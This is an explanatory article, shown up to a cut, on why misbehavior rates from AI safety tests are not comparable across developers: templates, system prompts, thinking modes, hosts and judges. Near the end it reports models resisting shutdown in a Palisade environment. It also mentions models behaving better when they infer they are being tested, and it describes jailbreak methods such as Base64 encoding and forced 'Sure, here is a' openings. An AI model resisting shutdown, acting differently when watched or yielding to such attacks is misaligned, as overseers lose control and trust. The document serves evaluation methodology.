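# Non-comparable inference settings in misbehavior tests across AI developers

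## What an inference setting is and how it enters a misbehavior rate

Companies, academics and government institutes test large language models for unwanted behavior, such as helping with a harmful request, deceiving a user or cheating on a task. The result is usually a misbehavior rate, the share of sampled responses or runs that a judge marks as showing a specified unwanted behavior. A gap between the rates of two developers' models can come from how the models were run, though readers often attribute it to the models themselves. To generate text from a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, someone has to choose what instructions come first, whether the model reasons before it answers, and how software picks each next word. An inference setting is any choice made in running a model, rather than training it, that can change its output.

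With most leading commercial models, outsiders make only some of these choices. The developer keeps the weights private and offers an API, a programming interface for sending requests to a model run by the developer or another host. APIs differ in which settings callers can change and in their provider defaults, the values used when the caller doesn't specify a setting. Two rates from the same test prompts can therefore come from models running under quite different conditions.

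*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators official guidance on choosing and documenting inference settings. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote it mainly for capability tests. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not cover misbehavior rates.

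### From the tester's message to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a hosted model will help with a fraudulent insurance claim. The tester sends a short message in a request that names a model. That name can be an alias, as when OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. The tester can also request a snapshot by name, which is a dated, fixed version of a model.

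The model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat template is the rule that turns the list of messages into that sequence and marks where each speaker's turn begins. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) ran one 32-billion-parameter model under different templates, including one with only labels for user and assistant, and the model's harmfulness scores changed even though its weights stayed the same. With a hosted model, the provider handles this formatting and the tester doesn't see it. OpenAI, for example, counts "non-visible formatting tokens" toward the limit on a response's length.

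A conversation may start with a system prompt, a set of instructions that normally carries more authority than the user's messages. Some interfaces add a developer message, which holds the application builder's instructions and ranks below the provider's instructions but above the user's. The two roles are not always separate. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, treats a system message to the older models o3 and o4-mini as a developer message. Following each developer's own recommendation also gives models different instructions. *Mood Matters* (2026) tested several open model families and put each family's recommended system prompt, where one existed, before the request. Tulu 3's prompt describes a "helpful and harmless" assistant, Gemma 3's describes only a helpful one, and the Llama 3 models ran with none.

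Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before the answer, and hybrid models can run with this mode on or off. The tester may be able to choose a reasoning effort, a named level such as low or high that tells the model how much to reason, or a token budget, which caps the number of tokens it may spend on reasoning. Defaults vary here too. OpenAI sets GPT-6.1 Sol to medium effort, while Anthropic's *Migration guide* gives high as the default for Claude Opus 5. Reasoning also counts toward the same length limit as the answer. OpenAI warns that a response can hit this limit before any visible text appears, and recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens. The 300-token cap in *Mood Matters* can work for a model that answers directly, but a reasoning model under the same cap might return no answer.

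For each token in the trace and the answer, the model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and software draws one. Temperature flattens or sharpens those probabilities, while top-p and top-k cut off unlikely continuations before the draw. Because of this draw, the model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the mean rate of such flips at 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

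Inference settings also include filters that run alongside the model. Anthropic runs classifiers for cybersecurity misuse alongside Opus 5 and lets callers have a refused request re-run automatically on another model, such as the older Opus 4.8. With that option on, some responses in a test of Opus 5 come from different weights. One set of weights can also have two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards.

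A test of an agent also involves a harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. A test of a consumer or coding product involves the whole product wrapper, which includes the instructions, tools, memory, filters and routing around the model. Either the harness or the wrapper can determine settings that the tester did not specify. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, one harness requested medium reasoning effort from GPT models, and another did not specify a reasoning setting.

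The last step is scoring by a judge, usually another language model with written criteria. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with twelve versions of its prompt, and DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The judge is not an inference setting of the tested model, since it acts only once the output exists, but it affects the rate. The International Network also separates scoring from generation. It advises that scoring should always be comparable across models, while how strictly to standardize the generation of responses depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

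### The rate as an expectation

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write the unsafe rate, a misbehavior rate for harmful requests, as an expected value:

$$R_j^s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[h_j(x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a request from a distribution $D$ of harmful requests, $s$ for the system context, and $y$ for a response from the model's response distribution, $\pi_\theta$. The function $h_j$ equals 1 when judge $j$ finds that the response gives substantive help with the request, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the average of $h_j$ over requests drawn from $D$ and responses drawn from $\pi_\theta$.

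This expression depends on more than the weights. A different system prompt changes $s$, and with it the probability of every response. Thinking mode and temperature have no symbols in the expression, but both change the distribution from which $y$ is drawn. A stricter judge changes $h_j$. Latif and colleagues state that the rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode and the decoding (sampling) settings.

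Since nobody can average over every possible response, testers estimate the rate from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each:

$$\widehat{U} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_j(x_i, y_{ik})$$

Many tests sample only one response per prompt ($K = 1$). *The Instability of Safety* estimates that relying on a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same fine-tuned models twice, with the same recorded settings and with the software always taking the most probable token, and got two different rankings. One model was 3.0 percentage points worse than the baseline in one evaluation and 5.5 points better in the other. They based their main analysis on eight responses per prompt instead. So a gap of a few points between two developers' models can be noise even when their settings match.

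The misbehavior rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Latif and colleagues distinguish three options: the final answer alone; the trace and the answer separately, with the response counted as unsafe if either is; and the complete output in one pass. Hosted models usually hide the trace, so testers can score only the final answer. A tester who scores an open model on its trace and answer, but a hosted model on its answer alone, gives the open model an extra chance to be counted as unsafe.

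Missing answers cause a similar problem. In the same study, VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts on one benchmark, and the judge marked 18.3% of those answers unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but a model that runs out of room before answering has not refused the prompt.

### Splitting a difference between two models

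Let $R_A(s_A)$ now be the rate of model A under its whole bundle of settings $s_A$, and $R_B(s_B)$ the rate of model B under its own, with the same prompts and the same judge. For any reference setting $s$ that both models offer,

$$R_A(s_A) - R_B(s_B) = [R_A(s) - R_B(s)] + [R_A(s_A) - R_A(s)] - [R_B(s_B) - R_B(s)]$$

The equation holds because the added terms cancel. The first bracket, the model part, is the difference between the two models' rates when both run under $s$. The other two, the settings parts, show how far each model's rate moved because the tester ran it under settings other than $s$.

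An invented example shows how much can hang on them.

| Invented misbehavior rates | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% |
| Model B | 9% | 7% |

A tester who leaves both models at their provider defaults might run A with thinking off and B with thinking on. A's misbehavior rate is then 4% and B's is 7%, so A looks safer by 3 points. With thinking on for both, B is safer by 5 points. The observed gap, A's rate minus B's, can be split using either setting as the reference. With "on" as the reference, the split is −3 = 5 − 8 − 0, where the model part is 5 points in B's favor and the 8 points are the drop in A's rate from turning thinking off. With "off" as the reference, the split is −3 = −5 + 0 + 2, and the model part favors A. Which model is safer therefore depends on the setting. The two references would give the same model part only if changing the setting moved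 both models' rates by the same amount.

Turning thinking on does not reliably move risk in the same direction across real models. Latif and colleagues found higher unsafe rates with thinking on at all four sizes of the open model Qwen3 that they compared, while *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking raised risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but lowered it at middle sizes. Opposite movements like those of A and B are therefore quite plausible.

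Some developers do not let outside testers switch a model's thinking off. Anthropic keeps thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and returns an error to a request that disables it, and OpenAI rejects the effort level "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-5.6 accepts it. If B had this restriction, the 9% would be missing from the table, and the split could not be calculated with "off" as the reference. The tester could still report that A misbehaves less often than B as configured (4% against 7%) but more often when both think (12% against 7%), and that thinking adds 8 points to A's rate. B's rate without thinking would stay unknown, and A's 8-point increase could not be used to estimate it, because thinking may change B's rate in the opposite direction. If, in addition, A had no thinking mode, the two models would share no setting of this kind, and the tester could compare them only as configured.

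Another weakness of the split is that settings with the same name can differ. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" differs even between models from one developer. "Off" can be unclear too. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* directs users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to an option that turns off only the thinking at the start of a response. Even when A and B both run at "high", some of the apparent model part may therefore come from the settings.

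### What a tester can see and control

Whether anyone can carry out the split depends on the interface. From the tester's side, settings fall into four kinds. A setting's kind can differ between interfaces, so temperature, for example, falls under more than one.

Testers can choose some settings themselves, usually including the system prompt, the limit on output length and, on many models, reasoning effort. However, one setting can restrict another. On Opus 5, Anthropic lets callers disable thinking only at high effort or below. Disabling it at the two higher levels returns an error on Opus 5 but worked on Opus 4.8, so testers can compare thinking on and off at maximum effort only on the older model.

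The tester can see other settings but not change them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that Claude Fable 5's temperature must be 1.0 or unset and that its thinking is always on. Because the tester knows these settings, they can often match them in the other model by running it at temperature 1.0 with thinking on.

On a hosted model, the tester cannot see settings such as the exact template, any instructions the provider adds, and the numerical precision at which the provider runs the weights. The International Network warns that faulty templates, reduced precision and provider-side changes can alter behavior in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate results. It advises evaluators to check early results against published scores from the developer or others. This is sensible advice for a capability benchmark, but it works for a misbehavior rate only if someone has published a figure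 from the same prompts, judge and visible settings.

Finally, one interface can offer a setting that another lacks. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests how models use tools. It fixed the random seed, the number that determines the sampling draws, for every provider that allowed it. Anthropic did not allow it, so the Claude models ran at temperature 0 without a seed, and Anthropic notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) set the temperature to 0 wherever it could and otherwise relied on the providers' "default deterministic or low-randomness" settings. That description would not fit Claude Fable 5, which only permits a temperature of 1.0.

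A missing setting can also go unnoticed. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers' models, ignores a temperature that a caller sends for Claude Sonnet 5 and lets the request succeed. Anthropic's own interface, by contrast, returns an error when a caller sets a non-default temperature on Opus 5. A tester who compares Sonnet 5 with other models through OpenRouter can therefore record temperature 0 for all of them, even though that setting was not applied to Sonnet 5.

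## Chat templates: how a conversation is turned into model input

Chat templates are easiest to study in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can usually download the template too. Developers fine-tune each model on conversations in one format. The model learns when to refuse in that format, so an unfamiliar format can disrupt its refusals. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial formatting error made several open models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

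### One exchange under two templates

Suppose a tester sends the system prompt "Be brief" and the question "What is 2 + 2?". Two families of open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, would receive quite different text before answering. OpenAI introduced gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and it publishes their format, which it calls harmony. Qwen3 uses a variety of ChatML, an older format that puts tool definitions in XML-style tags, as *ChatML vs Harmony* describes. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains Qwen3's template.

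| Part of the input | Qwen3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the template adds | None | A system message with the model's identity, knowledge cutoff, current date, reasoning effort and output channels |
| "Be brief" | Goes into a system message | Goes into a developer message, under the heading "Instructions" |
| Start of each message | A start marker and the role name, with the text on the next line | A start marker and the role name, then a second marker before the text |
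| End of each message | An end marker | An end marker, but a different one when the model finishes its answer or calls a tool |
| Tool definitions, if any | XML-style tags | Code resembling the programming language TypeScript, in the developer message |
| Cue for the answer | A start marker and the word "assistant" | A start marker and the word "assistant", after which the model names a channel |

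The channels are labels that gpt-oss puts on its output: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for the answer to the user. When the software adds an answer to the conversation history, it has to replace the answer's finishing marker with the ordinary end marker.

If the tester sends no system prompt, Qwen3 receives only the question. The older Qwen2.5 also receives a default prompt: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." For gpt-oss, the harmony format adds a system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives the date and a reasoning effort, which is medium by default. A comparison that reports "no system prompt" for all three has therefore used three different sets of instructions. Adding the same prompt to each does not fully remove the difference, because gpt-oss gives the tester's prompt lower priority than the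 system message, and OpenAI tells developers to leave the ChatGPT line in place. The date also changes the input daily unless the tester keeps it constant.

### A thinking switch made of text

Qwen3 writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. When a caller sets the option enable_thinking to false, the template inserts an empty pair of these tags directly after the cue for the answer, so the model starts writing where its reasoning already appears to be over. When the option is true, the template leaves the tags out, and the model may or may not produce reasoning. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, always inserted the opening tag, so the model always started in its reasoning section. The gpt-oss template controls reasoning with a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", and the lowest level is low.

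The Qwen3 model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, calls the empty tags a "hard switch" that strictly disables thinking. Qwen3 also accepts a control word in the request, which is a less reliable way to turn thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-4B. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model still averaged 12,506 tokens, compared with 16,466 with thinking on. The difference was proportionally much larger on the easier MATH500, at 1,583 tokens compared with 4,384. The long answers contained few of the words that usually mark reflection, such as "wait", so it is unclear how much of the extra text was reasoning. The paper tested mathematics and science questions, and a short refusal of a harmful request may leave less room for such extra text.

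A switch for thinking works only if its name matches the one the template uses. On many third-party servers, the switch for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is called "thinking", according to the company's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Qwen3's template uses enable_thinking, so a tester who sent it Kimi's option would leave thinking available and might not notice. The later Qwen3-Instruct-2507 models have no thinking mode, and Qwen no longer supports the switch for them. "Qwen3 with thinking off" can therefore mean either a hybrid model with thinking disabled or a separate set of weights.

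### Earlier reasoning in later turns

In a longer conversation, the template also controls how much of the model's earlier reasoning stays in its input. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends dropping the reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but keeping it between tool calls, because the model can call a tool partway through its reasoning. Qwen3's template applies a similar rule. It finds the last message that came from the user rather than from a tool, keeps the reasoning after that message and deletes any earlier reasoning. A model working on a user's third request therefore receives its first two answers but not the reasoning behind them.

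The Chinese developer MiniMax took the opposite approach with its M2 model, which receives all its earlier reasoning at every turn (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). A harness can omit that reasoning even if nobody intended it to. MiniMax (2025) found that many applications did omit it, and mainly blamed OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which does not support sending reasoning back to the model.

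MiniMax tested M2 with its earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded. Discarding it lowered the score from 87 to 64 on Tau² (a test of tool use in conversation) and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp (a web-research test), but only from 69.4 to 67.2 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), which used a different agent setup, deleting all earlier reasoning instead raised the average score from 62.67 to 71.78 and cut the input the agent read by 63%. Training may explain the difference, since MiniMax built M2 around keeping its reasoning.

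The size of the change is also hard to predict from the size of the deletion. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, randomly deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. A small deletion can change which tool the agent calls next, and therefore the rest of the run.

These experiments measured task success. The same change could plausibly increase or reduce misbehavior. A model that cannot reread its reasoning may lose track of a plan to deceive the user, but it may also forget why it decided that a task was harmful.

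### Who applies the template

A tester who runs open weights can print the finished text or its token numbers and check them before running the model. Even then, the tester may not be sure which format is correct. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user listed differences, mostly in tool calling, between the template that came with gpt-oss-120b and the format OpenAI had published. Lin and colleagues found that developers of older open models often documented their training templates poorly, and that many released weights without a template.

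A hosted model's provider may also change the messages before applying the template. Moonshot's own API, for example, renames earlier tool-call identifiers to match the pattern Kimi K2 expects. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's model-comparison platform, which cannot verify whether a proprietary model's response comes from the model alone or also from processing, routing or tools around it. The paper treats this as a possible confound in the platform's rankings.

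The same problem arises with refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested frontier models on biological research prompts and attributes the differences between the models to the whole route from request to response rather than to the weights. Nearly all the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, for safety policy. This suggests a standard refusal but does not show which part of the service produced it.

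### One set of weights at different hosts

Testers of open-weight models do not always control the template, because many people use these models through hosting companies. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers they tracked in late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The hosts differed in speed, how much text they accepted and which interface features worked. The researchers did not compare the quality of the answers.

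vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far the serving software can change results. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and compared it with Moonshot's own API on the same 4,000 requests. Moonshot's API returned 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM setup returned 218.

Most of the failures came from the template. vLLM passed along only the options that the template software explicitly declared, so it dropped the one that adds the cue for the answer. The input therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the conversation as stray code. Separately, the parser, the software that extracts tool calls from the model's text, discarded otherwise valid calls if their identifiers did not follow Moonshot's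 pattern.

After repairs to the template, the same weights produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's next tokens to those that fit the available tools. A test that counted calls to unavailable tools as misbehavior would find none through Moonshot's API and some through vLLM, even with identical weights.

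Moonshot routinely makes such comparisons with its K2 Vendor Verifier. In the November 2025 results, the share of tool calls with a valid structure ranged from 72% to 100% across hosts of K2-0905, and from 83% to 100% across hosts of K2 Thinking. Moonshot also checked whether each host's model called a tool on the same requests as its own API, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra calls. Because of random sampling, Moonshot's API averaged only 84% in repeated tests of K2-0905, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80%. Groq's calls all had a valid structure, but it scored 69.52%. Nebius scored 50.60% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot's API. The results call for some caution because Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, though it published the test code and half of the requests.

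*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot AI released with the later Kimi K2.6, traces many odd benchmark scores to users' sampling settings rather than to the host. Moonshot's API now enforces those settings in thinking mode and checks that callers send the earlier reasoning back. The newer verifier also includes long mathematics problems, because short tests can miss the damage from lower numerical precision.

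Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight or intermediate value. Hosts can reduce it, which is called quantization, to save memory and computing time. *KBF* (2026), which tests methods for identifying the model behind an API, queried GLM-4.7 through five providers whose versions ranged from 8-bit to 4-bit, all under the same model name. *compar:IA* warns that some hosts may not disclose quantization. *Token Arena* (2026) found that scores across 19 services running gpt-oss-120B varied by 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and by 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. It did not separate the effect of precision from other possible causes of these differences.

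These comparisons between hosts all measured capability, speed or closeness to a reference, not misbehavior rates. A 9.5-point gap in mathematics doesn't show how large the gap in harmful compliance is. In agent tests, however, lost tool calls can directly change the measured misbehavior rate. Suppose a model attempts one forbidden tool call in 20% of runs, and the harness rejects malformed calls. Suppose also that only 76% of calls are valid, as in the repaired vLLM setup, and that forbidden calls fail as often as others. The tester would then record a misbehavior rate of 15.2% instead of 20%, and the model would look safer only because some of its calls failed.

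### What a tester can detect

Malformed tool calls are the easiest sign to check for. A tester can compare each call with the tool's definition and record how often the model stops without calling anything. For Kimi K2, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* automatically compares results with those Moonshot published. For most other models, the tester would need to build a similar baseline.

Control tokens in the visible answer are another warning sign. Users in the forum discussion *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* reported that pieces of the harmony format appeared in the model's output. One participant blamed the model rather than the agent software. The cause cannot be identified from the visible text alone, because a wrong template, a faulty parser and a mistake by the model can all produce the same stray tokens.

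A tester can also send no system prompt and ask the model who it is. An unexpected name suggests that the template added default text or that a different model is answering. The expected name proves little, since Qwen3 correctly names its creator even though its template has no default prompt. For gpt-oss, the expected answer is "ChatGPT".

Some faults have no visible signs, and finding them requires a reference copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the tokens they returned with those from its own copy at a known precision. The hosts diverged by widely different amounts, but *DiFR* cautions that a harmless difference in template can look the same as heavy quantization. The vLLM engineer isolated the template's effect by applying the template on his own machine and sending the finished text to an interface that adds no formatting.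 Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault was in vLLM's handling of the template.

A host that passes these checks can still change later. *KBF* repeated its probes between March and May 2026, and one of eleven reference services, running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, drifted from its baseline as its error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.8%. The same shift appeared on the model's official API. A tester can notice a change in a closed model by repeating prompts in this way, but without the weights cannot tell whether the template, the precision or the model itself changed.

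## System prompts, developer messages and hidden instructions

The role markers in a template matter because developers train models to obey some speakers over others. For example, an application builder may tell a model never to discuss drug doses, and a user may then ask for one. How often the model gives the dose depends partly on whose instruction it ranks higher, and providers' interfaces express that ranking in different ways.

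### Who outranks whom

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels. Root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, come only from the spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can deliver them in system messages. Developer instructions rank next, followed by the user's. Guidelines rank last and are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies.

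This order is a training target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the spec. OpenAI last revised the spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention the ranking.

OpenAI's role names have changed. In its first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) called its own messages "platform" and noted that the developer role had formerly been called "system". It now uses "system" for its own messages. Callers put their instructions in a developer message or in a field called "instructions", and OpenAI ranks both ahead of user messages. According to a contributor to the forum thread *System and Developer Roles in messages and Instructions in Responses.Create?*, the API accepts a message labeled "system" for a reasoning model but downgrades it to "developer".

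OpenAI's instructions field applies to a single turn, while an initial developer message stays in the conversation when the caller links later requests to it. If a tester sends a safety rule in the instructions field only on the first turn of a ten-turn test, the other nine turns run without it.

Anthropic's interface has no separate developer role. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the caller's instructions normally go in a system field before the conversation. Callers can also add system messages later, and Claude receives them as system instructions rather than user text. Support for this feature may differ between hosts. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists Amazon Bedrock among the services without it, but AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives a Bedrock code example with Claude Opus 4.8. A test that adds an instruction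 halfway through a task may need checking at each host.

Some software removes the distinction between roles. One library that connects applications to many providers merges system messages into the first user message for Google's Gemma models, according to *Can I send system role messages mid-conversation?*. In the drug example, the builder's ban and the user's request would both arrive as user text. OpenAI's rule for conflicts at the same level would give priority to the later request. Gemma doesn't necessarily follow that rule, but nothing in its input would show that the ban came from the builder.

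The same test code can give a sentence different levels of authority in different models. A message labeled "system" becomes a system instruction for Claude, a developer instruction ranked below OpenAI's own messages for GPT-5, and ordinary user text for Gemma.

### Provider text that the caller cannot see

OpenAI can insert system messages into API requests, and it acknowledges in its spec that developers may not know about them. It promises transparency about significant changes of this kind in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, but makes no such promise for the API.

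Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying it. GPT-5 answered correctly, which revealed that it had a hidden system prompt. He then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt was added to the hidden one and did not replace it.

Users have also published what they believe to be the full wording. The version in the forum post *TO OPENAI*, from August 2025, includes a knowledge cutoff, the date and an instruction for GPT-5 to avoid heavy formatting. A later version for GPT-5.2, posted in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, includes instructions to answer concisely and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed either text, and a model asked to recite its instructions can invent or omit some of them.

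If the GPT-5.2 text is accurate, a tester who measures flattery without adding a system prompt would still be testing GPT-5.2 with an instruction against flattery, and might be testing a rival without one. Part of any advantage for GPT-5.2 would then come from a sentence that OpenAI could remove without retraining the model. The alleged text gives way to explicit instructions from users or developers, so a tester who knew about it could override it.

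Overriding hidden text does not always work. The user who started the same thread told four models to act as if the date were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave February 12, with the explanation that a system message containing that date outranked the developer's instruction, which is how OpenAI's order of authority is supposed to work. The published GPT-5.2 text contains no date, so that model may not have had a conflicting date. One reported answer per model is weak evidence, but GPT-5 mini's explanation identifies why the override failed.

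Many agent tests place the model in an invented company at an invented time. If a date in the hidden instructions contradicts the story, the model may infer that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or just differently. A model without a hidden date doesn't get this clue.

Tools can also add hidden text to the model's input. According to a bug report, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, attaching OpenAI's web-search tool adds about 4,400 tokens even if the model never searches, including a UTC date that the model uses instead of the developer's local date. A tester who gives two developers' models "web search" may also be giving one of them several pages of instructions that the tester hasn't seen.

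### How existence, wording and role can each move a rate

Two system-prompt conditions can differ in whether a prompt exists, what it says, and which message role it uses. Testers often change more than one of these at once.

The presence of a system prompt may itself affect how often a model misbehaves. Without one from the caller, the model relies on the defaults it learned in training and any text the provider adds. Even a bland prompt can make the request look like it comes from a deployed application. That might lower misbehavior if the developer trained the model to be careful with the public, or raise it if the model learned to defer to application builders. Prompts can also accumulate. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a supply chain in which several organizations each add a system prompt before the user's message reaches the model, and the constraints build up.

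The wording of a prompt has the most obvious effect. A reminder to be harmless can reduce compliance with harmful requests, and an instruction to finish a task no matter what can encourage cheating. Ordinary product instructions might matter too, since asking for short answers leaves less room for warnings or harmful detail.

In a model that follows the ranking of roles, moving a protective rule from the user's message to a higher role should lower misbehavior because the user can no longer cancel the rule, and moving a harmful instruction up should raise misbehavior for the same reason. The ranking matters only when instructions compete. OpenAI's spec treats user and developer messages interchangeably unless both are present, so a lone instruction should in principle have the same force in either role. OpenAI excluded developer messages when it tested Claude models, which avoided a mismatch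 in roles but left their handling of developer messages untested.

### Experiments that change the wording

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without a safety prompt. It used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and disguised them in several ways, such as encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, or adding a string of nonsense tokens meant to disrupt refusals. A judge model scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and scores of 3 or more counted as successful attacks.

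Six of the seven models received the same safety prompt, which described "a cautious assistant" that was "helpful, harmless" and promoted positive behavior. The comparison has no results for the seventh, Vicuna. The models had learned to respond appropriately through different methods: imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO).

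| Successful attacks | Base64, safety prompt on | Base64, off | Nonsense tokens, safety prompt on | Nonsense tokens, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (RLHF) | 22.1% | 31.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B (RLHF) | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 11.7% | 10.4% | 9% | 13% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT) | 96.2% | 92.9% | 85% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B-Anthropic (DPO) | 8.3% | 16.5% | 15% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B-Constitutional-AI (SFT) | 84.8% | 84.0% | 17% | 24% |

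The safety prompt made Llama 2 more resistant to both Base64 and nonsense-token attacks. For Mistral-7B-Anthropic, an open model trained partly on written principles, it halved the success rate of Base64 attacks but nearly doubled that of nonsense tokens. The prompt also changed a ranking, even though both models received identical text in each comparison. Without the prompt, Base64 attacks succeeded less often against the DPO version of Zephyr than against Mistral-7B-Anthropic (10.4% against 16.5%), but with it they succeeded more often (11.7% against 8.3%).

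Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The study reports the same Llama 2 configuration at 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in three Base64 comparisons. The discrepancy is larger for the SFT version of Zephyr. With the safety prompt on, the study reports it at 85% under nonsense tokens in one comparison and 95% in another that describes the same configuration, so the apparent 9-point benefit of the safety prompt for that model is doubtful. Mistral-7B-Anthropic's 3.5-point lead over the DPO version of Zephyr with the prompt on is also modest for 520 requests. Its 6.1-point deficit without the prompt is harder to attribute to chance.

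A sentence in the user's message had a much larger effect than the safety prompt. In every run in the table, this sentence instructed the model to begin with "Sure, here is a" if it knew the answer, and otherwise to say that it didn't know. When Machado and colleagues removed the sentence and kept the safety prompt, Base64 success fell from 96.2% to zero for the SFT version of Zephyr and from 85.2% to zero for Mistral-7B-Constitutional-AI. These zeros aren't necessarily refusals, because a small model may fail to decode the request. With nonsense tokens, removing the sentence instead raised the success rate of the DPO version of Zephyr from 19% to 33%.

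The study suggests that RLHF models vary less with the prompt than the others. But both of its RLHF models are Llama models from Meta, so something else Meta did could explain the difference. All seven models are small and old by current standards. The results show that the same safety prompt can affect models unequally, but not how large those effects are in current hosted models.

Wording can matter even more in agent tests, where the prompt sets the model's goal. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined an environment from Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which some models had resisted being shut down during a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning indicated that it treated finishing the task as its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models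 also complied when the prompt asked for shutdown only after the task was complete, which removed the conflict between the two goals.

The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a drive for self-preservation. Their result fits that explanation, but stating the priority explicitly also makes the order stronger, and a model with some tendency to resist might still obey it. Real instructions are often ambiguous too, so the rate under the original wording still helps show how a model handles unclear orders. It would be misleading only if used to measure how often the model disobeys clear ones.

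### Moving one instruction between roles

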